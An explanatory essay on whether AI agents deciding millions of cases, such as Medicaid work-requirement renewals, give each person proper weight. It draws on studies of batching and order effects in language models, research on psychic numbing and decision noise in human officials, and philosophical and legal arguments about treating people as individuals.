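# How AI agents treat individual cases when they decide about millions

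## The question and where a case can lose weight

Government agencies, insurers, online platforms and employers now use AI systems to decide individual cases in numbers no human office could handle. A system may remove a post, refuse a claim, score a grant application or suspend a worker's account. Whether each case still gets proper consideration at that volume is partly a technical question about consistency and partly a moral question about what a decision-maker owes the person affected. Philosophers have written about the attention one person owes another. Psychologists and public administration scholars have studied people who decide many cases, and more recently researchers have begun to run experiments on AI models.

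Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, is a current example. The trade news outlet Fierce Healthcare reports that from 2027 more than 18 million enrollees will have to show 80 hours a month of work, volunteering or study to keep their cover, unless their state judges them "medically frail". States must also check eligibility at least twice a year, according to Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026). For 18 million people, that would be about 36 million checks a year. Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma told KFF, a health policy research organisation, that they are using AI to help carry out the work rules. *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (Landi, 2026) reports that the federal government has since offered states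 an optional grace period through June 30, 2027, during which they can test and improve their systems without cutting off otherwise eligible people for missing the requirement.

Suppose one renewal file belongs to a woman of 46 who works irregular hours in a shop. Payroll data show she worked 31 hours last month. She has had no hospital stays, and nothing in her coded records matches the state's list of qualifying conditions. The file also holds a scanned, handwritten page in which her doctor explains that she has periodic paralysis, a rare inherited disorder. Her strength is normal on examination, but two or three mornings a week she wakes unable to move her legs for several hours, and no employer has kept her on a fixed shift.

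A caseworker with only this file to decide would probably pause at that page. The rest of the file suggests that she is not exempt, but the page explains that this evidence is misleading because she looks well on the days when she is examined. The caseworker might grant the exemption or ring the doctor. Suppose the same case is instead one of a million that an AI agent decides. Her file might be fourteenth in a group of twenty-five, or come straight after ten files that plainly failed the test, or arrive without the scanned page because the software that prepares the files passes on only diagnosis codes. Her circumstances are the same each time, so if the verdict changes, the cause is in the process, where she can't see it.

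### Attention and weight

Moral attention means noticing the morally important facts of a case and letting them affect the decision. The idea goes back to the French philosopher Simone Weil (1909–1943), for whom loving one's neighbour meant being able to ask "What are you going through?" (Ploughshares, *Simone Weil's Practice of Attention*). Weil thought an attentive person sets aside their own projects to receive the other "just as he is" (quoted in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Simone Weil*, 2018). She distrusted searching, because someone eager to find something settles too quickly on a substitute. The renewal file fits this description fairly well, since a reader who looks for a listed diagnosis finds none and moves on.

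The British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch (1919–1999) took the word "attention" from Weil, who was her main source according to Panizza's *Attention in Iris Murdoch (1919–1999)*. Murdoch described attention as a "just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". Her best-known example, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, concerns a mother-in-law, M, who thinks her son's wife, D, rude and juvenile. M recognises her own jealousy and snobbery, looks again, and finds D spontaneous and youthful. M had never let her low opinion show, and Murdoch imagines that D has moved away or died, so that no outward behaviour can change. Murdoch used the example to show that moral activity can be wholly inner.

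Nobody can audit a benefits system on that basis, so the definition used for such systems has to differ from Murdoch's. Under this definition, a fact has received moral attention only if it can change what happens. Murdoch also wrote about individuals, one at a time and mostly people whom the perceiver knows, rather than about offices. Weil did write about bureaucracy, which she described as "a new species of oppression" in which the division of labour keeps most workers from thinking about what they do.

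Per-case weight is how much one person's interests count in a decision, regardless of how many other cases there are. Full weight does not guarantee a favourable verdict or require equal time, since an easy file may need very little. Weight is also distinct from attention. A system might register the woman's paralysis accurately and still give little weight to the loss of her cover compared with the cost of a mistaken exemption. Another might be set up to protect every claimant but do nothing for her because the doctor's page never arrived. People's concern can weaken as the number affected grows, an effect psychologists call psychic numbing. Whether anything similar happens in a model's decisions is an empirical question.

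None of this depends on whether a model feels anything. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) told 16 language models to act as evaluators for a charity and allocate up to five dollars to people in need. The models then rated themselves from 1 to 7 on words such as "distressed" and "compassionate". Raiyan treats these ratings as useful behavioural proxies because they correlate moderately with the donations (about 0.35 to 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match). He leaves open what, if anything, lies behind them.

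A simpler test for the woman with periodic paralysis is to run her file with and without the doctor's page. If both runs end in refusal, the page had no influence on the verdict, however sympathetic the wording of the letter. If the outcomes differ, a third run is worthwhile, replacing the page with one about a healed sprain, because a model might respond to the mere presence of a medical note.

### How a model handles a file

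A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, computes which token (a short word or part of a longer one) is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The operator supplies a prompt, which here might contain the state's rules on medical frailty, an instruction to answer "exempt", "not exempt" or "refer", and the woman's file. The prompt and whatever the model has written so far make up the context, which is everything available to the model as it produces the next token. The verdict depends only on the context, what training has fixed in the model, and a little randomness in the computation. A page left out of the context therefore can't help the woman, and she might be harmed if somebody else's file is included.

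Other people's files get into the context mainly because tokens cost money. Suppose the rules take up 2,000 tokens and each file takes up 400. With one file per prompt, the model reads 2,400 tokens per file. If an operator puts 25 files behind a single copy of the rules, which is known as batching, that falls to 480 tokens per file, a saving of 80%. Over a million files, the total drops from 2.4 billion tokens to 480 million. These figures are made up, but the saving is close to what research on text annotation has found. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research in which batches of 25 to 100 items saved more than 80% of token costs and lost less than two points of accuracy.

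When an operator batches items, the model no longer judges each one in isolation. By the time it writes its verdict on the twelfth item in a batch of 25, it has read the other 24 items and its own eleven earlier verdicts, and nothing in the standard design of these models keeps them from influencing the twelfth. Xie and Alanwar give the example of a school question about how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition. The student wrote that the optimum lies within the range, and a human grader marked this correct. A small model, Qwen3-4B, also graded the answer correct when it stood alone, with a probability of 0.97. In two random batches the same model graded it only partially correct, with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.85, and in a third batch it graded it correct again. Rewording the instruction, by contrast, did not change the verdict.

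This is a single answer, picked as an illustration, from a model far smaller than the best available, but it shows that a confident verdict need not be separable, meaning that it depends only on the case itself. Judging each file in a separate prompt also need not cost full price. With a cached prefix, the provider's computers process the shared instructions once and reuse the result for each prompt, which recovers most of the cost, according to Xie and Alanwar.

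Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, either because the prompt tells them to or because their developers trained them to. This reasoning becomes part of the context, so it can change the verdict. In the renewal case, a model might write that normal strength between attacks is typical of periodic paralysis, which would make an exemption more likely. It might just as easily write three sentences about the 31 hours instead. Reasoning also uses tokens, so operators have a reason to limit it.

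An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The program opens a file, the model requests the payroll record, the program fetches it and adds it to the context, and the model returns a verdict, which the program records before opening the next file. Designers can clear the context between files or keep everything in one conversation, which saves tokens but leaves the model's previous verdicts in the context. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked whether a model still judges an eleventh item fairly after ten refusals, and compared verdicts in a clean conversation with verdicts after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. Across twelve models and three kinds of task (code review, content moderation and nutrition), the earlier answers shifted the probability of a "no" by roughly five percentage points on average.

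### Reading an effect size

Temkit also reports that shift as a Cohen's d of 0.17, ignoring the sign. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the data are. For example, a system that scores applicants' need from 0 to 100 might give files with a personal story an average of 62 and equivalent files without one an average of 60. If the standard deviation within each group is 10 points, d is 2 divided by 10, or 0.2, which researchers usually call small. A large effect, 0.8, would require a gap of eight points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a random file with a story scores higher than a random file without one about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. At a d of 0.8, it scores higher about 71 times in 100.

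Raiyan measured the identifiable victim effect in AI models, which is how much more they gave to one described person than to a group described only by a number. The effect size (d) was 0.22 pooled over all the models. At the extremes, it was 1.56 in models trained to follow instructions and −0.85 in models specialised for reasoning, which gave more to the group. Telling models to think step by step raised the average effect from 0.15 to 0.41, so written reasoning does not reliably make them treat cases more evenly.

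A small shift can affect many people when an agent decides millions of cases. If each of a million files came after a run of earlier refusals, and the five-point shift carried over to them, about 50,000 people would be refused who would not have been in a clean conversation, and each refusal would look ordinary.

It is also easy to mistake a large d for a large gap. Because d divides the gap by the spread, a model that returns nearly the same amount every time can show a very large d for a trivial gap. A gap of 40 cents gives a d of 1.6 if the standard deviation is 25 cents, but 0.2 if it is two dollars, as it might be among human donors. Raiyan compares the pooled 0.22 with a human average of about 0.10 and calls the effect in models roughly twice as large. That difference could reflect less variation in the models' amounts, so readers need the gaps in dollars to judge whether models are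 twice as partial to a story.

### Where the weight goes

The woman's case can lose weight in the model's own valuations, in how her file is fed to the model, or in the system people have built around it.

Valuations are the trade-offs that training has left in the model, which affect its decisions even when it has a single, complete file to judge. They would be at fault if the model decided her case differently depending on whether the doctor described the same facts vividly or in flat clinical prose, or if it gave less weight to the loss of her cover because the prompt mentioned that a million others were waiting. A wrong verdict on her file alone would not prove this, since the model may have learned too little about periodic paralysis. Proving it requires comparing verdicts on the same medical facts when only the wording or the number of people waiting changes.

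Feeding covers the batch a case arrives in, its position in that batch, and the conversation so far. A model that judges her file correctly on its own can get it wrong when the file is batched with others. When Xie and Alanwar put the same 2,000 items per task into different random batches, five models of modest size changed 11 to 22% of their decisions on harmful comments and short school answers. Yet the models' overall agreement with human labels stayed close to what it was when they graded items one at a time, because some items moved up while others moved down. An agency that tracks only total accuracy would therefore miss these changes.

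A case can also lose weight through choices people make before and after the model runs: which documents it gets, what question it must answer, which answers it may give, and whether anyone reviews a file marked "refer". In the article that Stanford Health Policy summarises, Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy say language models are good at pulling specific facts from clinicians' handwritten notes and flagging uncertain cases for staff. They think it is riskier to let AI decide whether someone is medically frail, which depends on whether a condition is "serious or complex" and whether it "significantly impairs" work. They also expect that states using predictive tools will have to choose between limiting wrongful removals and limiting the risk of federal action over ineligible people who stay enrolled. That choice determines much of the weight the woman's case gets before any model has her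 file. The choice of vendor matters too. Thirty states plan to keep their existing vendors, and sixteen of those report using a company whose earlier eligibility algorithms made enough errors to prompt complaints to the Federal Trade Commission.

These faults need different repairs. A better model won't restore a page that the scanning software dropped, and putting only one file in each prompt won't correct a model that discounts people without a story. One fault can also hide another. If only diagnosis codes reach the model, the woman may get the same refusal in every batch and at every point in the queue. The system will look consistent because the page that set her apart was never in the context.

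## What happens to people who decide about many

The caseworker who would pause at the doctor's page had only that file to decide, but most caseworkers have hundreds. Psychologists have run experiments, usually with students or paid online participants, on how much people value a life or a person in need when there are many others. Political scientists and economists have watched officials at work and analysed their decisions. The psychology experiments are more famous, but several did not produce the same results when other teams repeated them.

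### Lives as a share of the total

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 54 students to imagine themselves as officials of a small developing country, choosing among four programmes of about equal cost. One would create jobs and another would repair roads. The other two would each supply enough clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme with the jobs and roads programmes, but not with the other water programme, on a scale from −6 to +6. On average they leaned slightly towards the water programme for the small camp (0.45) and slightly against the one for the large camp (−0.20). Nearly all the students then said that both water programmes would save the same number of people. But when asked directly at the end,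 44% thought it better to save lives in the smaller camp, while 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger camp.

In a second experiment, 162 students considered the camps one at a time. A plane carrying water-purifying equipment would keep about 1,500 sick people alive wherever it went. The equipment would meet another 45% of the need for clean water in a small camp and another 2% in a large camp. The students chose to send the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time. These figures leave out the 17% of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more people in a small camp.

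A third group, of 165 students, played the chair of a foundation and decided how many lives a new treatment must save to deserve $10 million. About 65% required more lives when the disease was more common. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, and their median was 100. But when the same students saw three treatments side by side, with the lives each would save, more than 60% ranked them by the number of lives saved.

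The researchers called the pattern psychophysical numbing, after psychophysics, the study of how sensations grow with a physical stimulus. A common formula in that field is V = kNᵇ. Here N is the number of lives, V is the value people put on them, k is a constant and b measures how quickly the value grows. Every life adds the same value if b is 1, but if b is 0.5, a hundred lives are worth only ten times as much as one, so each counts a tenth as much as a life saved alone. Earlier research that Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite put b at 0.32 for the perceived size of wars, so ten times the deaths made a war seem about twice as large. When the same tolls were given as deaths per day, b rose to 0.99 and the numbing nearly disappeared.

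Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. Both repeats of the plane experiment reproduced the original result. Camp size accounted for 62% and 24% of the variation in people's ratings, once other factors were set aside, compared with 55% in the original. In all three repeats of the experiment with four programmes, people preferred to save lives in the larger camp, the opposite of the original result.

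One possible reason is that the plane scenarios gave the percentage of the need each flight would meet, while the programme descriptions gave numbers of people. *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2007) describes an experiment in which students gave more support to an airport safety measure that would save 98% of 150 lives than to one that would save 150 lives. Saving 98% of anything sounds like a success, but it is hard to judge whether 150 lives is a lot. If this is right, the people in the plane experiment were responding to the percentage, and their feelings about refugees had little to do with it.

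### One child, or eight

In 1987, Americans gave more than $700,000 to the family of Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old girl who was trapped in a well in Texas for 58 hours. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, listed four ways in which a child like her differs from the unknown children whom better preventive care would save. The public knows a lot about her, she will certainly die without a rescue, she is the only person at risk, and the accident has already happened. They then had people rate scenarios that differed in these respects. The proportion of the at-risk group that could be saved mattered most. Jessica's case is an extreme version of the small camp, because rescuing her saves everyone at risk.

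In a field experiment reported in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) asked people to donate towards a house for a needy family, without telling them anything about the family. Some people read that the charity had already selected the family, and others read that it would select one later. People gave more when the family was already chosen. By this standard, every claimant in a benefits office is identifiable, because each file already belongs to a particular person.

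In the best-known test, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people at a university five dollars each for an unrelated survey. They then gave each person a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to the charity Save the Children. One version showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. The other gave figures on food shortages, such as three million hungry people in Zambia. People who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, while those who read the figures gave $1.17.

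Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. After the lesson, gifts averaged $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the figures. The lesson made people more consistent, but only by reducing what they gave to Rokia. The difference between gifts to Rokia without the lesson and gifts in the other three groups was large, with a Cohen's d of about 0.85. In a further experiment with 159 people, adding the figures to Rokia's story produced a similar drop without any lesson. Gifts averaged $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.43 for her story with the figures, and $1.14 for the figures alone. People who did arithmetic problems beforehand also gave less to Rokia than people who answered questions about feelings, but the arithmetic had no clear effect on gifts in response to the figures.

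Warning an agency's staff about vivid stories might make them more even-handed, but these results suggest it could do so by reducing help for people with such stories, without increasing help for anyone else. The comparison between Rokia and the figures is imperfect, though, because the letters differed in length, imagery and content, and the money went to Rokia in one condition and to general relief in the other.

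Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov (2005) also varied the number of children. They asked Israelis to contribute to a treatment that would cost about $300,000 in total and save either one sick child or eight. In one of the studies Slovic describes, people gave far more to a single child from the group than to all eight together. Kogut and Ritov also asked people to choose between one of the children and the other seven, and 69% chose the seven. As with the ranked treatments, people gave more weight to numbers when they could compare the options directly.

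Slovic also reports an experiment he ran with Daniel Västfjäll and Ellen Peters, which suggested that concern could drop with only two children. Swedish students could donate to Rokia, to a boy called Moussa, or to both together. They gave less to the pair than to either child alone, and felt less positive about giving. How good they felt about donating also correlated less strongly with how much they gave (0.19 for the pair and 0.52 for each child alone). Västfjäll and colleagues later developed this work in *Compassion Fade* (2014), whose title is their term for a fall in both feeling and helping as the number of people in need rises.

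### What the replications found

Demonstrations of compassion fade were common by the time *Helping one or helping many?* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the field, and researchers disagreed mainly about the explanation. But the size of the effects was already in doubt. A meta-analysis of 41 results on the identifiable victim effect (Lee and Feeley, 2016) had found an average correlation of 0.05. This is equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.10, the same as the human average that Raiyan used as a benchmark for language models. One of the studies, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. The effect was reliable mainly when people were asked for money and shown a photograph of a child in poverty who bore little blame for it. A renewal file has no photograph, and most claimants are adults, whom people blame more readily.

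Even 0.05 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish small studies if their results are striking. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies with a method that corrects for this and got 0.002. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticises the method because it averages over several statistical models, including one that assumes no effect, and so can pull the estimate of a real effect towards zero. The reanalysis is therefore better evidence that the average effect is small than that it doesn't exist.

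Maier and colleagues also ran their own version of the Rokia experiment and found no identifiable victim effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* page, part of an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only recorded attempt to replicate the experiment and classes it as failed. Majumder and colleagues (2024) repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans (1,835 after exclusions), compared with just over a hundred participants in the original. They detected no effect on what people would give from the number of children, from names and pictures, or from the combination.

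These failures also have weaknesses. Gilad Feldman co-authored all three replication papers (Ziano et al., Maier et al. and Majumder et al.), so they are not fully independent. Majumder et al. asked about hypothetical money with a five-dollar limit, and about 36% of people in one condition offered the maximum, which leaves little room for any difference to show.

Other studies had similar results, however. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022), co-written by a researcher from Slovic's own institute, Decision Research, describes an experiment in which 1,177 people saw either one child from Darfur or eight. Those who saw eight felt more compassion, but there was no clear difference in what people would donate. The experiment tested Cameron and Payne's (2011) influential idea that people suppress their feelings for a large group when they expect to be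 asked for money. Expecting such a request made no difference to the result. Meier's *Compassion for all* found that real crowdfunding projects with larger perceived groups of victims raised more money, although such projects may differ in other ways too.

It is therefore hard to defend the general claim that people automatically care less about each person as the numbers grow. There is better evidence that people respond to proportions. When they judge one option at a time, the share of a problem it would solve strongly influences them, at least if they can see the percentage. People also tend not to scale their help to the number it reaches. Majumder and colleagues' participants offered about three dollars whether there was one child or eight, which is less than 40 cents each for eight. The five-dollar limit ruled out an eightfold increase, but the amounts barely changed. So the value per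 child can fall steeply even when a study finds no compassion fade.

These participants made only one or a few decisions, none as part of a job, and the donors among them were giving away their own money. Officials, by contrast, make decisions all day, under rules, about people who may come back to complain.

### How a person becomes a category

The political scientist Michael Lipsky described that kind of work in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, who deal directly with the public and have substantial discretion over what each person gets. Many of them took the job to help individuals, but there is never enough time to do that properly. Lipsky thought extra capacity would not solve this because a better service attracts more demand. The workers' agencies also have conflicting goals, and supervisors can count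 closed cases far more easily than they can tell whether the decisions were good.

Officials cope by sorting people into a few categories that the agency knows how to process. They ask the questions that settle the category and set aside the rest of the person's life. They ration their time through queues, forms and appointments. Some favour the clients most likely to succeed, a practice known as creaming. In time they may also come to see certain clients as undeserving or beyond help, which makes it easier to live with what they can't do. Lipsky argued that these routines effectively become the policy, because they determine what the public gets.

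An official in such an office would soon classify the woman with periodic paralysis as "31 hours, no listed condition". The official might feel as much sympathy for her as for anyone else and still never reach the doctor's page, having already settled on the category. This differs from psychic numbing, and more compassion would not necessarily fix it. But Lipsky's account is a synthesis of observations and does not estimate how many verdicts would change if officials had more time.

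Bernardo Zacka, a political theorist, worked as a receptionist at an American anti-poverty agency and drew on the experience in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017). He argues that front-line officials have to balance efficiency, fairness, respect and responsiveness to people's needs. Balancing all four is exhausting, and officials tend to drift towards one of three narrower dispositions. Some become indifferent and simply process people. Others become enforcers, who look for people cheating the system. Others become caregivers, who do everything they can for the person in front of them, even if others have to wait.

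A disposition affects what an official notices before there is a decision to make. An enforcer reads that the woman's strength is normal on examination and sees a reason for suspicion. A caregiver rings the doctor and spends an hour on the case while the queue grows. An indifferent official finds no matching code and moves on. Zacka doesn't think the caregiver is the model for the others, because the people waiting also had a claim to part of that hour. He places some hope in colleagues with different leanings, who can challenge one another's habits.

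### The case before, the hour and the clock

In *Decision Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), the economists Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue measured one effect of deciding cases in sequence on American asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely, as when someone who has seen three heads expects tails. Similarly, a judge who has just granted asylum might feel that the next applicant is unlikely to deserve it.

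The asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted the previous case. Chen and colleagues estimate that about 2% of decisions would have gone the other way if not for the order of the cases. The effect was stronger after two grants in a row, and among judges who granted asylum about as often as they refused it. Judges with very high or very low grant rates were less affected, presumably because fewer of their cases felt close.

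In an experiment, the loan officers reviewed real applications, and those on flat pay were up to 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had approved the previous one. Stronger rewards for accuracy reduced the effect. Umpires were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if the previous call had been a strike, and the effect was larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone. Cameras record where each pitch went, so the researchers could confirm that these were mistakes, but no such record exists for asylum decisions. Chen and colleagues could not entirely rule out a contrast effect, in which a strong case makes the next one look weaker, but under either explanation an applicant's chances depended on the case before theirs.

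Evidence that fatigue affects decisions is weaker than its fame suggests. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole, by eight Israeli judges. Within each session, the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who lose more often, tended to come up just before a break. Some of the decline may be due to tired judges, but the data can't show how much.

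Time pressure has a clearer effect, and it does not necessarily make decisions harsher. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2017) studied American patent examiners, who get less time for each application as they are promoted. With less time, they searched less thoroughly and granted more patents. Granting is quicker because an examiner who wants to reject an application has to find grounds and write them up. In a benefits office, refusing may well be quicker if an exemption requires a call to a doctor and a written justification. A manager who wants to predict how time pressure will affect decisions could start by measuring how long approvals and refusals take.

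### How much officials differ

Who decides a case matters much more than the order in which cases are heard. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared asylum judges in the same court who heard applicants from the same country. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences between the applicants can hardly explain a gap that wide.

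Disability benefits are closer to the renewal case. American disability offices assign applicants to examiners more or less at random, which allowed Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand (2013) to estimate that the final outcome depended on the examiner for about 23% of applicants. A woman whose strength is normal whenever a doctor examines her would very likely be among that 23%.

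Those studies compare similar groups of cases. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a more direct test in *Noise* (2021), in which underwriters at an insurance company priced the same files. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%.

These figures are a reasonable starting point for judging a machine, but they are easy to misuse. Xie and Alanwar's models changed 11 to 22% of their decisions when the other items in the batch changed. This is not directly comparable to the 23% for disability examiners, which covers the full range from the strictest examiner to the most lenient. Two examiners picked at random would disagree less often than that, and the models' figure measures how often the same model changed its decision on the same item. A closer human comparison is the 2% of asylum decisions that depended on the order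 of the cases, and the models did much worse than that. However, the 2% reflects only the effect of the judge's own recent rulings and misses anything else that might make a judge inconsistent.

A fair test would give officials and the model the same files, then repeat those files some weeks later, mixed in with different cases. The agency would learn how often officials disagree with one another and with their own earlier verdicts, and how the model compares on both. If the agency knows only how often the model agrees with past decisions, it can't tell whether the model is making mistakes or departing from an inconsistent record.

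### Which causes could affect a model

In Slovic's explanation of numbing, attention and mental images produce feelings, and those feelings move people to help. *Attentional mechanisms in the generation of sympathy* supports part of this explanation with evidence that attention contributes to sympathy. A model could show the same pattern without having any feelings, because it learns from text written by people, including many charity appeals built around one child. It may also have learned from accounts of the original experiments, which are far more widely known than the replications. Neither these possibilities nor the weak results in humans establish whether a given model favours people with stories.

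AI agents do not tire as people do. A model's parameters stay the same from one case to the next, so if each case starts in a clean context, the model that decides the millionth case is the same one that decided the first. Performance may still change over a long conversation, but the cause is the accumulated text.

The limit an operator sets on how much a model may write before it answers is a counterpart to time pressure on people. The case of the patent examiners suggests that a tight limit might favour refusal if the instructions require a reasoned explanation for an exemption but accept a single word for a refusal. This effect may not occur, but it is easy to test for by requiring an explanation for both.

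Comparison with the last case is easier to prevent in a model than in a judge, because a designer can clear the model's context between cases. If earlier verdicts remain in the context, the human results don't reliably predict the direction of the error. The asylum judges were more likely to deny asylum after granting it in the previous case, while the models in Temkit's experiments tended to repeat their previous answers.

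Lipsky's categories could carry over almost unchanged, because people write the forms, the codes and the list of permitted answers. A model doesn't need the shortcuts that officials used to protect themselves from impossible workloads, but it can still reproduce them, either through those forms or through training on the officials' past decisions. Zacka's dispositions could carry over too, since a prompt that dwells on fraud may produce something close to an enforcer. In an office with many caseworkers, someone who gets an enforcer this year may get a different official at the next renewal, or a colleague may step in. If one model with one prompt decides every renewal in a state, the same leaning applies to everyone there, including the woman with periodic paralysis each time her case comes up.

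## Deciding what each case is owed

Before an agency can test whether its system treats the woman with periodic paralysis properly, it has to decide what proper treatment is. Past decisions are a poor standard, since they depended heavily on which official handled the file. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about what to use instead. Some start from what a decision-maker owes each person, and others from the errors the whole system makes. A more recent argument concerns what happens when one system repeats the same error everywhere.

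### The person's own facts

People often complain that an official treated them as a statistic and not as an individual. Erin Beeghly, in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018), calls this objection "disarmingly slippery" and examines four readings of it. On one reading, the official is at fault for relying on a false generalisation about a group. That doesn't explain what goes wrong in the renewal case, because most people whose strength is normal on examination probably can work a regular shift. An official who refuses the woman for that reason still misses the explanation of why she is an exception.

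Generalisation itself can't be the fault either. The doctor's page is persuasive only because it relies on a generalisation about how periodic paralysis tends to behave in patients. The legal scholar Eidelson accepts this in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013). For him, treating people as individuals means respecting their autonomy, or their capacity to shape their lives through their own choices. This requires a decision-maker to give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of those choices, and not to disparage the person's capacity to choose. Eidelson later used the idea to examine whether a government that classifies people by race fails to treat them as individuals.

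This fits part of the woman's file. Her attempts to hold a job are evidence of how she has tried to live, and a system that treats 31 hours as idleness ignores them. But she did not choose her disease, and the main reason to exempt her is medical. A benefits system needs a wider principle under which the decision-maker considers any reasonably available fact that bears on the legal test, whether or not it reflects a choice.

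Whether information is reasonably available depends partly on the time and money it takes to get it. An official with hundreds of files might fairly say there was no time to read every attachment. That excuse is much weaker when a language model reads the files. If the doctor's page is 400 tokens long and the operator pays two dollars per million tokens, reading it costs less than a tenth of a cent. It is harder to say when the agency owes her a call to the doctor, because that still takes a person's time.

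### The pattern of errors

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar who studies online platforms, is more concerned with the system as a whole. Her *Governing Online Speech* (2021) describes how platforms moved from an approach she calls "posts-as-trumps", centred on individual posts, to one that balances interests across the system. She has since described content moderation as "a project of mass speech administration" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2022). In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argues that correcting individual errors is too limited a form of governance. She wants lawmakers to focus on the decisions platforms make before any individual case arises.

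A made-up Medicaid example shows how much a decision made before any case is handled can matter. Suppose a state has a million files, and 50,000 of them belong to people who are medically frail. Under a lenient setting, the system misses 10% of the frail people and wrongly exempts 2% of everyone else, so it wrongly refuses 5,000 people and wrongly exempts 19,000. Under a strict setting, it misses 30% and wrongly exempts 0.5%, so it wrongly refuses 15,000 people and wrongly exempts 4,750. The strict setting makes fewer errors overall (19,750 compared with 24,000), but it wrongly refuses three times as many people. An official who hears appeals one at a time would struggle to see this, particularly as many people never appeal.

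But error rates aren't all that matters. Suppose two systems each miss 10% of frail people. One reads every doctor's letter and sometimes misjudges it, while the other never opens the letters and relies on diagnosis codes. Under the second system, nothing the woman's doctor wrote could have helped her. She could reasonably object to that even if no other state had a lower error rate.

An agency can respect both concerns by taking a sample of files, checking in each one whether a relevant fact could have changed the verdict, and reporting how often it could not. The result describes the whole system, as Douek would want, but it measures something each person can claim.

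### The same mistake everywhere

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman are less troubled by a single arbitrary decision. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), they argue that a lender who turns down a good borrower for a silly reason mainly fails to serve its own interests, and that borrowers have no general right to a well-run lender. Racial discrimination does wrong the borrower, but for reasons other than arbitrariness. They worry more that many lenders or employers may use the same system, or different systems trained on the same data, so that one quirk can shut the same person out of a whole field.

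Suppose a qualified person applies to 20 employers, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the employers' errors are independent, there is practically no chance that all 20 will reject this person. If all 20 use the same system and it reads the same application each time, the chance is 10%. The expected number of wrongful rejections is two in both situations, so the average error rate is the same.

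Creel and Hellman suggest making each decision with a model picked at random from several that perform about equally well. In their example, one model finds nine of the ten best applicants but misses Juan, while another does equally well but misses Alice. Picking between the models at random gives both applicants a chance at some of the jobs.

Their argument applies only partly to public benefits. They limit their claim about single decisions to fields such as hiring and lending, where no specific criteria bind the decision-maker. Medicaid has legal criteria, and if the woman meets them, even one arbitrary refusal wrongs her. The concern about repetition still applies, because she can't take her file to a competing agency and the same system will check her again within months. But a random draw would be the wrong remedy, since it would leave her entitlement partly to luck. If several good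 models disagree about her file, that is a reason to send it to a person.

In Creel and Hellman's scheme, a competent model has rated each successful applicant among the best. Batching a random mix of files in each prompt could also stop the same person from losing every time, but if a verdict changes because of somebody else's file, there is no comparable reason for the new result.

### What the law requires

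In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive adds duties when platforms make decisions about workers.

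In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Article 22 of the GDPR can therefore apply even when someone else formally takes the final step. But the article mostly governs whether a machine may decide alone, and it sets no detailed standard for how closely the decision must follow the facts of the person's case.

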